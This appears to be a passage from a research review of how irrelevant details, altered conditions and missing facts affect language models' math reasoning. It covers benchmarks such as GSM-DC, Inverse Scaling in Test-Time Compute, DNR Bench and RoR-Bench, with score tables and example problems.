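Related-entity distractors caused the most errors. Across groups of models, error rates were 46% to 94% with these distractors, 24% to 81% with orthogonal attributes and 27% to 86% with null effects. In one example, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats two and puts the rest in bags of two, which fills 14 bags. The distractors are that her sister has 18 lollipops, a shop is selling 50 more and a friend eats three a day. Gemma 3 12B added both the sister's and the shop's lollipops to Jean's and answered 48. Qwen3-8B excluded the shop's lollipops and ignored the friend's habit, but after much back-and-forth in its reasoning it counted the sister's and answered 23.

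All of these numbers count lollipops, so adding them gives a plausible total. The solver has to keep track of who owns which lollipops. A price or a walking time is easier to reject because adding it to a number of lollipops makes no sense. A canceled plan usually comes with a cue such as "but didn't."

GPT-4.1 and one native speaker with mathematical training checked that each altered problem still had the same answer. They kept 3,685 of a possible 3,750 problems (98%), which suggests a much looser standard than GPT-5.5 applied in the 2026 audit. At least one of the problems they kept is doubtful. Julia plays tag with 18 children on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, and the question is how many more she played with on Monday. In the added text, 15 more children came to play on Tuesday, so a reader could fairly wonder whether Julia played with them too.

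The team's remedy, DAGGER, has a model write its solution as a graph instead of prose. The model labels each quantity as relevant or as a distractor, and a program calculates only the quantities the final answer depends on. After training on this format, Gemma 3 12B lost 12.0 to 14.4 points when distractors were added, instead of 22.5 to 23.6, and it used about a ninth as many tokens as Qwen3-8B. In a separate comparison on MSVAMP, training without the relevance labels lowered accuracy on distracted problems from 65.4% to 60.4% but hardly changed it on the originals.

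Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) wrote Bengali distractors by hand for *BanglaMATH*, adding one to four to each of 60 school problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 both lost about 20% in accuracy with two distractors. In one problem, the correct answer is that Mintu has 10 toy cars and Sentu has 14. Adding that they have fewer than 25 in total doesn't change the answer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to 6 and 10, which breaks one of the original conditions. The prompt told the models to give only an answer, without steps, which probably made them easier to mislead. The 20% figure is also imprecise because the test had only 60 problems.

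### English sets with firmer guarantees

A few newer English tests control the added material more tightly but leave out the leading reasoning models. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, recreated GSM-NoOp with a process that included human checking. They studied Llama-3.3-70B and two smaller models for comparison, none of which is a reasoning model. They found that Llama internally solves a problem in four stages: dropping the details of the story, choosing the operations, filling in the numbers and calculating. They traced the failures on GSM-NoOp to the second stage. Gemma's answer to the lollipop problem looks like this kind of error, since most of its arithmetic was sound but it added the wrong things together.

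Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, surround the target problem with complete problems of the same type, which ensures that the added material is irrelevant. They then repeat the target question and tell the model to answer only that. Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters stayed fairly accurate on math as the number of extra problems grew. The models did worse when the extra problems shared the target's topic but needed a different operation, which fits the results with related-entity distractors.

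This seems to conflict with the steep losses in small models when Sun and colleagues added more sentences. The position of the added text may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues kept each problem intact, while Sun and colleagues inserted sentences in the middle of the story. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled the sentences of all the problems together, average accuracy on math fell from 89.5% to 55.1%.

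*CogMath* (2025) tested the full DeepSeek-R1 on altered GSM8K and MATH problems. R1 did better than every other model in the study but scored lower than it did on the original problems. That comparison combines several kinds of alteration, including paraphrased and reversed problems, so it doesn't show how R1 handles irrelevant clauses.

### Size, language and clause quality

The table sorts the main results by language and by how the researchers checked the added material. The MGSM-Pro losses are for problems with new numbers, and the figures from Sun and colleagues are for problems with one added sentence that contains a number.

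| Test | Language | Check on the added material | Loss in large models (points) | Loss in small models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, all clauses | English | None applied | GPT-4o about 32 | Not tested |
| *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, audited clauses | English | Two language models | 0 to 2 | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | English | None reported | o3 1.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.0 | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B 11.5 |
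| *MGSM-Pro* | English | Human review and automatic checks | Gemini 3.0 Pro 1.2, GPT-OSS 120B 1.4, GPT-5 4.8 | GPT-OSS 20B 8.3 |
| *MGSM-Pro* | Five low-resource languages | Human review and automatic checks | Gemini 3.0 Pro 1.1, GPT-OSS 120B 4.4, GPT-5 −0.2 | GPT-OSS 20B 9.3 |
| Al Nazi and colleagues | Bengali | GPT-4.1 and one person | No baseline | Qwen3-4B and 8B 14.2 to 19.9 |
| Prama and colleagues | Bengali | Written by hand | Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 about 20 | Not tested |

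Size best separates the models that still fail from those that mostly do not. GPT-OSS 20B lost about six times as many points in English as the larger GPT-OSS model. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, size also mattered far more than reasoning training. Neither o3 nor GPT-4o lost more than 2 points when a sentence containing a number was added, although only o3 is a reasoning model. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which was trained on R1's reasoning, lost 11.5 points, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was not, lost 9.6.

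MGSM-Pro concludes instead that robustness doesn't depend on model size. But it measured the whole drop in accuracy from the original problems, and much of that drop came from the new numbers. Its best evidence is Google's Gemma 3 family, in which the irrelevant sentence alone lowered accuracy in English by 4.1 points for the 4B model, not at all for the 12B and by 4.0 points for the 27B. Golikov and colleagues also found a weakness that persists in larger models. When open models had to solve several unrelated problems in a row, those with as many as 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the later ones.

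Part of the large models' advantage comes from their higher starting scores. Adding one irrelevant sentence with a number lowered o3's log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 and Llama3-8b-instruct's by 0.4. The advantage is clearer with more irrelevant text. At the largest amount tested, o3's log-odds fell by 0.9 and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's by 1.8, but Llama3-8b-instruct's drop was again about the same as o3's.

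The 2026 audit showed that clause quality has the largest effect on the size of a drop, but it explains less of the difference between models because every model in a test gets the same clauses. Doubtful clauses could favor large models if those models are better at guessing what the question-writer meant, but this is unlikely to explain GPT-OSS 20B's difficulty with the example about Janet's uncle and his apples.

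Language separates the models least well. The evidence for severe losses in Bengali is limited, because one study measured them only for small models and the other didn't let its models show their working. In the second study, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 20% in Bengali, compared with only 2.1 points in English on MGSM-Pro.

Irrelevant text may still hurt even large models on harder problems. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.7% to 81.3% on the 2025 AIME problems when the prompt also contained random documents, a loss of about two of the 30 problems. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that a red herring lowered models' scores by about 12 points on graduate economics problems, whether or not they reasoned by default. Models without a reasoning mode tended to settle on one wrong answer, while reasoning models wavered between answers. Large models may therefore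 ignore irrelevant sentences in grade-school math partly because the math is easy for them.

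## Experiments on what makes models more or less distractible

Irrelevant material can lower a model's accuracy for several reasons, and the drop looks much the same in each case. To tell the causes apart, researchers have varied the number of distractors, the length of a model's reasoning or its training data, and measured how the drop changed. Ambiguous wording may explain much of the drop on problems with clauses like those used in 2024, but not errors on problems where the added material provably doesn't affect the answer.

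### Problems built as graphs

GSM-DC, the test set from *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, offers that guarantee. A program builds each problem as a graph whose nodes are quantities. An arrow from one quantity to another means the second depends on the first. The arrows never form a loop, so the program can always find an order in which to calculate the quantities. It then picks out the solution path, the chain of quantities that leads to the answer.

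One problem in the paper asks how many meat markets the Arts Campus has. The solution path has three quantities:

- The Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets.
- The Science Park has one more Zion market than that, so 4.
- The Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion markets, so 16.

The expected answer is 1, because GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5, to avoid errors with large numbers.

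The program then adds distractors. In this problem, one distractor is that the Engineering Campus has 4 T&T supermarkets, a number that nothing else depends on. Another, the number of seafood supermarkets on the Arts Campus, is the sum of all three quantities on the solution path, but none of them depends on it, so its value can't change the answer. Finally, the program turns each relationship into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

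The team tested Grok-3-Beta, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and three Llama models (70, 8 and 1 billion parameters). They left reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 to future work. The problems had two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination. Each prompt included five worked examples and a description of which quantities depend on which.

The team scored the models' working as well as their final answers. Path accuracy requires a model to use every quantity it needs and no others. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be right. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less, partly because calculating an unneeded quantity counts as a path error even if the model never uses the result.

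Distractors did more harm on longer problems. The team describes the error rate as growing with the number of distractors raised to a power. For Grok-3-Beta, that exponent rose from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The 0.49 figure doesn't fit the step scores. It would make errors 3.8 times as common with 15 distractors as with one, but Grok-3-Beta's error rate went from 57% to 81%, which is only 1.4 times as high.

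These low scores also reflect the unusual format. GPT-4.1 solved 96.4% of the original English problems in MGSM-Pro, yet it failed about three quarters of the five-step GSM-DC problems with a single distractor. In one published failure, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 modulo 5 as 0 instead of 4. This mistake in unfamiliar arithmetic may have had nothing to do with the distractors.

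### Practice with distractors

To test the effect of training, the GSM-DC team trained copies of the smallest Llama model on 30,000 problems each. One copy's training set contained only clean problems, and the others' contained problems with few distractors (light), more (medium), many (hard) or a mixture. The table shows step accuracy in percent. The training problems had up to 15 steps, and the last two columns show results on longer ones.

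| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16 to 22 steps, clean | 16 to 22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

The model trained on clean problems lost 46 points when the test problems contained distractors. Training on hard distractors cut the loss to about 4 points without hurting performance on clean problems. The model trained on light distractors lost even less, but only because it did much worse on clean problems to begin with. None of the models did well on problems longer than those they were trained on.

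On problems of up to 15 steps with distractors, the clean-trained model took a wrong path 58.7% of the time and miscalculated on the right path 5.4% of the time. The model trained on the mixture did so 25.3% and 1.5% of the time, respectively. So most errors came from choosing the wrong quantities, and practice with distractors mainly reduced these errors.

This is strong evidence that practice matters, because the copies differed only in their training data. But the test problems came from the same program as the training problems. As with the small Llama model that learned the sibling puzzle, a model may learn to handle one format without becoming generally robust.

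The team also tried checking the model's work at each step. A second model, trained on correct and faulty solutions, scored each partial solution, and a search kept the best-scoring candidates and extended them by another step. On problems with distractors, this raised the hard-trained model's accuracy from 78.0% to 79.5% at familiar lengths and from 18.6% to 24.2% on longer problems. The clean-trained model gained only half a point at familiar lengths. Search can only choose among the steps a model proposes, so it probably helps little when nearly all of them follow the wrong path.

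### Longer reasoning on trivial questions

Reasoning models can check whether a detail matters, which might help them resist distraction, but the more they write, the more chances they have to find a use for that detail. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions that need almost no reasoning. In a typical prompt, you have an apple and an orange, and the question is how many fruits you have. The prompt also includes one to five distractors, but the answer is always 2.

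One set of 2,500 questions used numerical statements, such as probabilities, as distractors, and another used snippets of Python code. The team varied the length of reasoning in two ways. The first was to tell the model in the prompt how much to reason, with a budget of up to 16,384 tokens for Claude models and a low, medium or high setting for OpenAI's. The second was to set no budget in the prompt, collect five responses to each question and rank them by length.

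| Model | Numerical distractors, larger budget | Numerical distractors, longer responses without a budget | Code distractors, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | Similar fall | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% |
| o3 | Stable | Slight fall, still above 92% | Rose from a lower starting point |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No comparable fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors | No significant change |

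Changing a model's reasoning budget gives better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors than comparing responses of different lengths. R1's errors in its longest responses don't prove that length caused them, because a confusing question could lead a model both to write more and to get the answer wrong. Changing the budget avoids this problem, but a model may take an instruction to think hard as a sign that the question is difficult. The team therefore also told models that they didn't need to use the whole budget. Claude models still did worse with larger budgets, although Opus 4's decline on the code questions was smaller.

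OpenAI's models mostly ignored these distractors but had trouble with trivial questions that the team wrote to resemble famous puzzles. In one, a room of *n* people has a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. With a reasoning budget set, o3 did better on these questions as the team added more distractors, probably because the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to recognize and o3 was less inclined to apply the puzzle's usual solution.

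One printed response by Opus 4 shows how longer reasoning can go wrong. In the prompt, you have a board game and a video game. The prompt also includes a 13% chance that they came from abroad, a 61% chance about who gave them to you, and a friend's remarks that you probably have no more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 answered 2. With the largest budget, it reached the correct interpretation more than once but abandoned it and answered 13 × 2 = 26. Its explanation was that the word "calculate" suggested using the given numbers mathematically.

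The effect depends on the kind of distractor. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. Gema and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on GSM8K and on the GSM-IC problems with the most tempting distractors. These were the problems closest to the altered GSM8K sets, and longer reasoning did not clearly change accuracy on them. However, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems, fewer than on the counting questions, so they may not have reasoned long enough to hurt their accuracy.

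Worked examples helped on another task, predicting students' grades from their habits. As its reasoning grew longer, Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Eight or 16 examples with real grades largely corrected this in most of the models. Worked examples had not restored the stronger models' performance on GSM-NoOp in 2024, but in the grade task they showed which details mattered.

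### Simple prompts under a length limit

*DNR Bench* ("Don't Reason Bench"; Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) reports the most lopsided results against reasoning models. Its 150 prompts call for a short reply, often that the question has no answer. Some refer to a document that doesn't exist, and others contain a contradiction or lack a necessary fact. One group describes a hard research problem that a relative's colleague is working on, then asks how the model has been lately. The right response is to answer that friendly question and ignore the research problem.

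The table shows overall scores across the five groups of prompts, in percent. The instructions told models to point out when a question had no answer, contained an error or didn't ask for anything.

| Model | No instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 40 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 49 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 3 |

A response had to succeed within 1,000 tokens, including any reasoning, so these scores partly reflect response length. Without instructions, R1 and o3-mini wrote up to 70 times as much as GPT-4o. Hashemi and colleagues report that both models beat GPT-4o on average when they had the instructions and unlimited space, so the near-zero scores don't mean that the models couldn't find the right answer.

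The instructions also lowered scores on the friendly questions. GPT-4o's score fell from 84% to 8% and Claude's from 80% to 4%, because both models followed the new instructions and stopped answering the question at the end. The scoring is also inexact. In the conference version, Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) report that the automatic grader agreed with human labels on 85.4% of a sample of people's replies.

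Some of the long responses show a model trying to use irrelevant numbers. One prompt describes a lakeside concert, includes two small calculations that give 1 and 17, and asks for the color of the stage curtains. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning wrote more than 27,000 tokens. It repeated the same passage 120 times, speculating that the number 1 might mean white or that 17 might suggest a color because it is prime. GPT-4o correctly replied in about 300 tokens that the prompt didn't give the color.

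### Irrelevant text that shortens reasoning

Irrelevant material can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) placed long passages of Shakespeare before 400 olympiad-level math problems. All five models tested reasoned less and solved fewer problems. The table shows results for three of them.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
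|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |

The study's largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, came from a different test, in which Gemini 3 Flash answered a science question after an unrelated one in the same conversation. Its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy much.

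The models understood the task. In the reasoning that the team inspected, they mentioned the Shakespeare briefly, dismissed it and moved on. Their reasoning got shorter mostly because they checked less. For Qwen3-32B on competition problems, the reasoning before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4%, and the reasoning after it shrank by 36.1%.

One experiment shows that the extra text itself made Qwen3-32B end its reasoning sooner. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that the model had almost finished, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model generate them again after prompts with different amounts of irrelevant text, keeping the earlier reasoning identical. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a second look,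 also became less common. Prompting and targeted further training did little to reduce the models' sensitivity to the extra text.

Distractors may have lengthened reasoning in one study and shortened it in another because the studies used different types of material. *Lost in the Noise* grouped distractors by similarity to the question and found that greater similarity went with longer reasoning and lower accuracy, whereas longer distractors did not lead to longer responses. A probability attached to your two games seems relevant, so a model considers it at length. A Shakespeare play is easy to dismiss, but it may still change how soon the model stops checking.

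The second effect is probably small for grade-school problems. When the team repeatedly sampled answers to 30 of the olympiad problems, most of the accuracy loss was on problems that were already medium or hard for the models.

### Prompts, training examples and rewards

*Lost in the Noise* also compared several ways of making models more robust. Only one of its 11 tests, the 2025 AIME competition, is purely mathematical. The others include questions about documents and social bias, as well as customer service tasks that require software tools. The hardest distractors were passages that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

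The team compared four methods. The first was a prompting method meant to help the model find relevant material in a long text. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate good answers to questions with distractors. The other two were forms of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only the final answer, and the other added a reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information during the reasoning. The table shows average scores across the 11 tests with the hardest distractors.

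| Model | Untrained | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Reward for answer | Reward for answer and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning made both Qwen models worse, which the team attributes to the models forgetting skills they already had. Rewarding correct answers helped the two smaller models considerably, and an extra reward for finding the right source added about 2 points for each model.

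The averages exaggerate some of the gains because they are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. Prompting more than doubled the average of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, but nearly all of that gain came from one customer service test, where its score rose from 0.8% to 3.5%. The largest gain that the team reports for the extra reward took Qwen3-4B's average to 55.5 with random documents, but that figure appears to be a mistake, because the 11 scores behind it have a harmonic mean of 44.7.

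On the AIME problems, the extra reward gave no consistent advantage. With the hardest distractors, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 14.4% to 27.2% after training with a reward for answers alone, and to 25.5% with both rewards. Qwen3-30B started at 55.3% and scored slightly lower after either kind of training. The team reports that the extra reward also improved results without distractors, so some of the gain may reflect better problem-solving in general rather than resistance to distraction.

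### Three explanations compared

These experiments bear on three explanations of why models use irrelevant details.

| Explanation | Prediction | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training problems, every number is needed | Practice with irrelevant numbers should remove most of the loss | Practice cut a small model's loss on GSM-DC from 46 points to 4 | Claude Opus 4 ignored extra numbers when it reasoned little |
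| Long reasoning finds a use for any detail | With distractors, a model should do worse the longer it reasons | Claude models failed more counting questions with larger budgets | Longer reasoning did no clear harm on GSM-IC |
| Training rewards only the final answer | Rewarding the use of relevant information should help more than rewarding answers | An extra reward for the right source added about 2 points | Rewarding answers alone also helped smaller models |

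The first explanation has the strongest experimental support, at least for small models. Its premise is also plausible, since *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (2024) found irrelevant conditions in 3.8% of 500 sampled MATH problems and in none of the 508 problems in SingleEq, a set of school algebra problems. The poor results of fine-tuning in *Lost in the Noise* don't refute the explanation, because forgetting may have hidden any benefit from the practice.

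GPT-4o lost about twice as many points on GSM-NoOp as o1-preview did, so long reasoning can't have caused most of the losses in 2024. In Bengali, reasoning models also lost fewer points than most other models, although Al Nazi and colleagues found that the reasoning models wrote about five times as much. The counting questions show only that longer reasoning can make particular models more distractible.

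There is less evidence for the third explanation. If rewarding only final answers made models distractible, the problem should get worse during reinforcement learning, the stage that uses those rewards. Rodionov and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on competition problems with and without a long irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 3.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, by 2.5 after training on preferred answers, and by 2.0 in the finished model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. These differences are too small to establish an improvement, but they provide no evidence that reinforcement learning made distraction worse.

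The first two explanations can both be true. Training may teach a model to expect that every number belongs in the calculation, and long reasoning may give it more chances to act on that expectation. Opus 4's answer of 26 games fits this account, because the model had already found the right answer but rejected it for leaving the other numbers unused. A direct test would be to give a large reasoning model practice with irrelevant numbers, then check whether longer reasoning still lowered its accuracy. No published experiment seems to have done this.

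## Problems whose conditions were changed

A model can solve an irrelevant-clause variant by ignoring the added words, but ignoring the changed words in a changed-condition variant leads to a wrong answer because the solution depends on them. On a 2025 test of changed-condition problems, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each solved about 86% of the original problems but fewer than a third of the altered ones. The gaps of 56 to 64 points are far larger than those reasoning models show on new names and numbers, although the test's design probably accounts for part of them.

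### Two cars that never meet

Two cars set out at the same time from cities 300 km apart and drive toward each other, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. The distance between them shrinks by 130 km every hour, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300 / 130). If they drive away from each other instead, the distance grows by 130 km every hour, so they never meet.

Changing only the numbers in a problem can't distinguish a model that works out what follows from the condition from one that recognizes a familiar type of problem and applies the usual solution. If two cars start from cities 400 km apart and drive toward each other at 50 and 30 km/h, a model might divide the distance by the sum of the speeds out of habit and still correctly answer 5 hours. That method fails only when the condition changes and the cars drive apart. A model could therefore show a near-zero gap on template variants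 while hardly reading the condition at all.

The gap also means something different here, because it compares two different problems. A model could do worse on the altered problem because that problem is harder, as many of Huang and colleagues' hard variants of competition problems are. The problem with the cars driving apart needs no calculation, so difficulty is a poor explanation for a wrong answer.

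### RoR-Bench

The example comes from RoR-Bench, a set of Chinese problems from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company. Seventeen native speakers collected simple problems from the internet, mostly brain teasers and children's puzzles, and altered each one (Yan, Xu and colleagues, *Recitation over Reasoning*, 2025). Each altered version had to require a completely different solution, have only one reasonable answer and stay as close as possible to the original wording. At least one of six moderators then checked each pair. The set has 158 pairs of text problems, about half of them mathematical, and 57 pairs of image problems.

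Each model attempted every text problem five times, and GPT-4o compared the responses with the answer key. The table shows the average percentage solved. Its last column shows the results when the prompt guaranteed that the wording was correct. The scores date from April 2025 and are unchanged in the version published that December.

| Model | Originals | Altered | Gap (points) | Altered, with guarantee |
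|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 56.2 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 63.8 | 26.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.0 | 24.9 | 61.0 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 80.0 | 25.1 | 55.0 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 50.5 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 54.3 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 21.3 | 51.7 | 27.9 |

Long reasoning gave no clear advantage. o1 scored highest on the altered problems, but its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be chance, because a score near 30% on 158 problems has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Claude did slightly worse with its reasoning mode on. The reasoning models have larger gaps mainly because they did better on the original problems.

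o1 also tended to fail on the same altered problems. If it had a 29.9% chance of solving each one on each attempt, it would have solved about 83% of them at least once in five attempts, but it solved only 43%. Random slips can't explain that gap. Either o1 misread the same problems every time, or its answers kept disagreeing with the answer key.

Models seem to do worse on altered problems when they recognize the originals. Many of the image problems use famous optical illusions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 had the highest scores on the original image problems, from 87% to 91%, and the lowest on the altered ones, from 15% to 19%. Yan and colleagues found that these models were much more likely than the others to identify where an image came from.

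The December version adds o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only on a few printed examples, which both models failed in English translation. There seem to be no published scores on the full set for either model or any newer one, and no 2026 re-run.

### How good the answer keys are

In one example, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for eight hours with a 3 km/h current. It covers 18 × 8 = 144 km, and the return trip at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. In the altered problem, the boat drifts downstream, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and the return trip takes two hours. According to the transcripts in the April version of the paper by Yan and colleagues, o1 answered 12 hours to both problems.

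Even this example is less certain in English. Native speakers told the team that "drifting" doesn't make clear whether the engine is running, while the Chinese verb does. o1 noticed the change when the prompt used "floating" and "drifting" together. A reader commenting on the Hugging Face page for *Recitation over Reasoning* reported that o1 seemed to have improved on the problem. The problem about two cars is also less clear in English. The two Chinese versions differ by one character, but the English phrase "in opposite directions" can describe cars that are approaching each other.

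Some of the altered problems are questionable in any language. In one, a police officer running at 5 m/s chases a thief who is 100 meters ahead and runs at 3 m/s, which takes 100 / (5 − 3) = 50 seconds. The altered version adds that the thief hasn't noticed the officer, and changes the answer to 100 / 5 = 20 seconds. This assumes the thief is standing still, but a thief who hasn't noticed the police could be walking, or running for some other reason. Strictly, the time can't be determined.

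Another puzzle asks how four people with one swimming ring can cross a river within 17 minutes. In the altered version, three of them can swim, so everyone can cross in 10 minutes. A model that gives the traditional 17-minute schedule has probably missed the change, but that schedule still meets the question's 17-minute limit.

The team checked GPT-4o's grading of o1 by hand and found 20 arguable cases among 314 responses. In 12, o1 had partly noticed the change but assumed something else; in seven, it gave a different valid answer; and in one, the grader was wrong. If all 20 involved altered problems and counted as correct, o1's score on altered problems would rise by about 13 points to roughly 43%, still half its score on the originals. On a subset with easier-to-verify answers, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 92.2% to 37.4%. Doubtful answer keys and grading therefore explain some of the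 gap, but probably not most of it.

### The typing-error objection

If someone asks when two cars driving apart will meet, the question most likely contains a mistake. A model that answers "2.3 hours" may have noticed the odd wording and corrected it without saying so, which is often what users want. This objection is strongest for problems like the two cars, where the question assumes that they will meet. It is weaker for the drifting boat, because boats do drift and nothing in the problem looks like an error.

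To test the objection, the team told the models to follow the literal wording and guaranteed that the problems were correct. On the altered problems, o1's score rose from 29.9% to 41.0%, and R1's from 22.7% to 26.3%. With the guarantee on both the original and altered problems, the gap was 45.2 points for o1 and 59.8 for R1. o1's gap therefore shrank by about a fifth, and R1's by much less.

That rules out the simplest form of the objection, that models would answer correctly if told the wording was intended. But a model may still treat the wording as a mistake despite the guarantee. In R1's reasoning, the team often found remarks that the problem might suggest one thing but should perhaps be treated in the usual way. Reasoning models as a group were more likely than other models to note a possible trap and then assume the normal problem was meant. How often o1 did this is hard to say because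 its full reasoning is hidden.

The guarantee also made some models interpret problems too literally. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. When asked whether a coin game was fair, it answered that the problem didn't define "fair".

Examples helped about as much as the guarantee did. o1 scored 43.9% and R1 scored 27.8% when the prompt included five other altered problems with their answers. They scored 49.4% and 29.0% when it included the guarantee, the original version of the test problem and that version's solution.

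Yan and colleagues conclude that silent correction is part of the problem, but that the main cause is probably overfitting to standard solutions. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the results of two small models trained with reinforcement learning. When problems stated rules that contradict known facts, the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%.

### Problems with no solution

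Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution. In one, the solver must find a ball of a different weight using an inaccurate balance. The table shows how often, in percent, models recognized such problems as unsolvable. The example in the last column is another such problem.

| Model | No help | Guarantee | Guarantee and one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.8 | 26.9 | 41.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 6.3 | 10.6 | 24.4 |
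| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 13.1 | 30.6 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.6 | 16.3 | 46.9 |

R1 succeeded on only 5 of 160 attempts without help, and it improved the least when given a guarantee that the problem was correct. The guarantee helped every model in the table, even though a reader could take it to mean that the problem has an answer.

Altered problems that have no answer lower the overall scores only slightly. Without them, o1 would have solved about 34% of the altered problems and R1 about 28%. Most of the gap comes from altered problems that have an answer.

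### Originals that models already solve

The team chose original problems that leading models could solve. As with GSM-IC, this raises the baseline and probably widens the gap, so the score on the altered problems is more informative than the gap.

The originals are also mostly classic puzzles, which a model has probably seen many times with the same solution, so it is especially likely to give the usual answer. The test shows that models can fail to read a condition, but a 60-point gap on altered classics doesn't mean that they misread 60% of ordinary questions.

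Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people fall for altered riddles too, but they report no human scores. They also don't report what share of wrong answers match the original problem's answer, which would be the most direct evidence of recitation. Their scores therefore don't distinguish recitation from other mistakes.

### GSM8K problems with a missing fact

Removing a necessary fact is a simpler way to change a condition, and GSM-Plus included such variants in 2024. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models this way in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. They deleted one condition at random from GSM8K problems that had two or three numerical conditions, then had people remove any problem that was still solvable, which left 582. A model succeeded if GPT-4o judged that it had identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

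The table shows results from April 2025.

| Model | Abstained when a fact was missing (%) | Tokens, complete problems | Tokens, fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 55.7 | 348 | 838 |
| o1-mini | 40.0 | 449 | 762 |
| o3-mini | 23.7 | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5 | 1,226 | 3,246 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 24.6 | 519 | 2,302 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0 | 246 | 219 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9 | 212 | 202 |
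| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5 | 156 | 103 |

Most of the reasoning models abstained on incomplete problems less often than the other models did, and they wrote two to four times as much on these problems as on complete ones. o1 is the exception, with the highest abstention rate in the table. Of the two Qwen models, which are the closest comparison, the one trained on R1's reasoning abstained little more than half as often as the other. All eight models abstained on fewer than 2% of complete problems, so none was overly cautious.

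Reasoning models usually noticed when a problem obviously lacked the information needed to answer it. In another set, Fan and colleagues paired stories with unrelated questions, such as a story about Paco's cookies followed by a question about how many pencils "she" has. o1 abstained on 99.0% of these problems and R1 on 84.3%.

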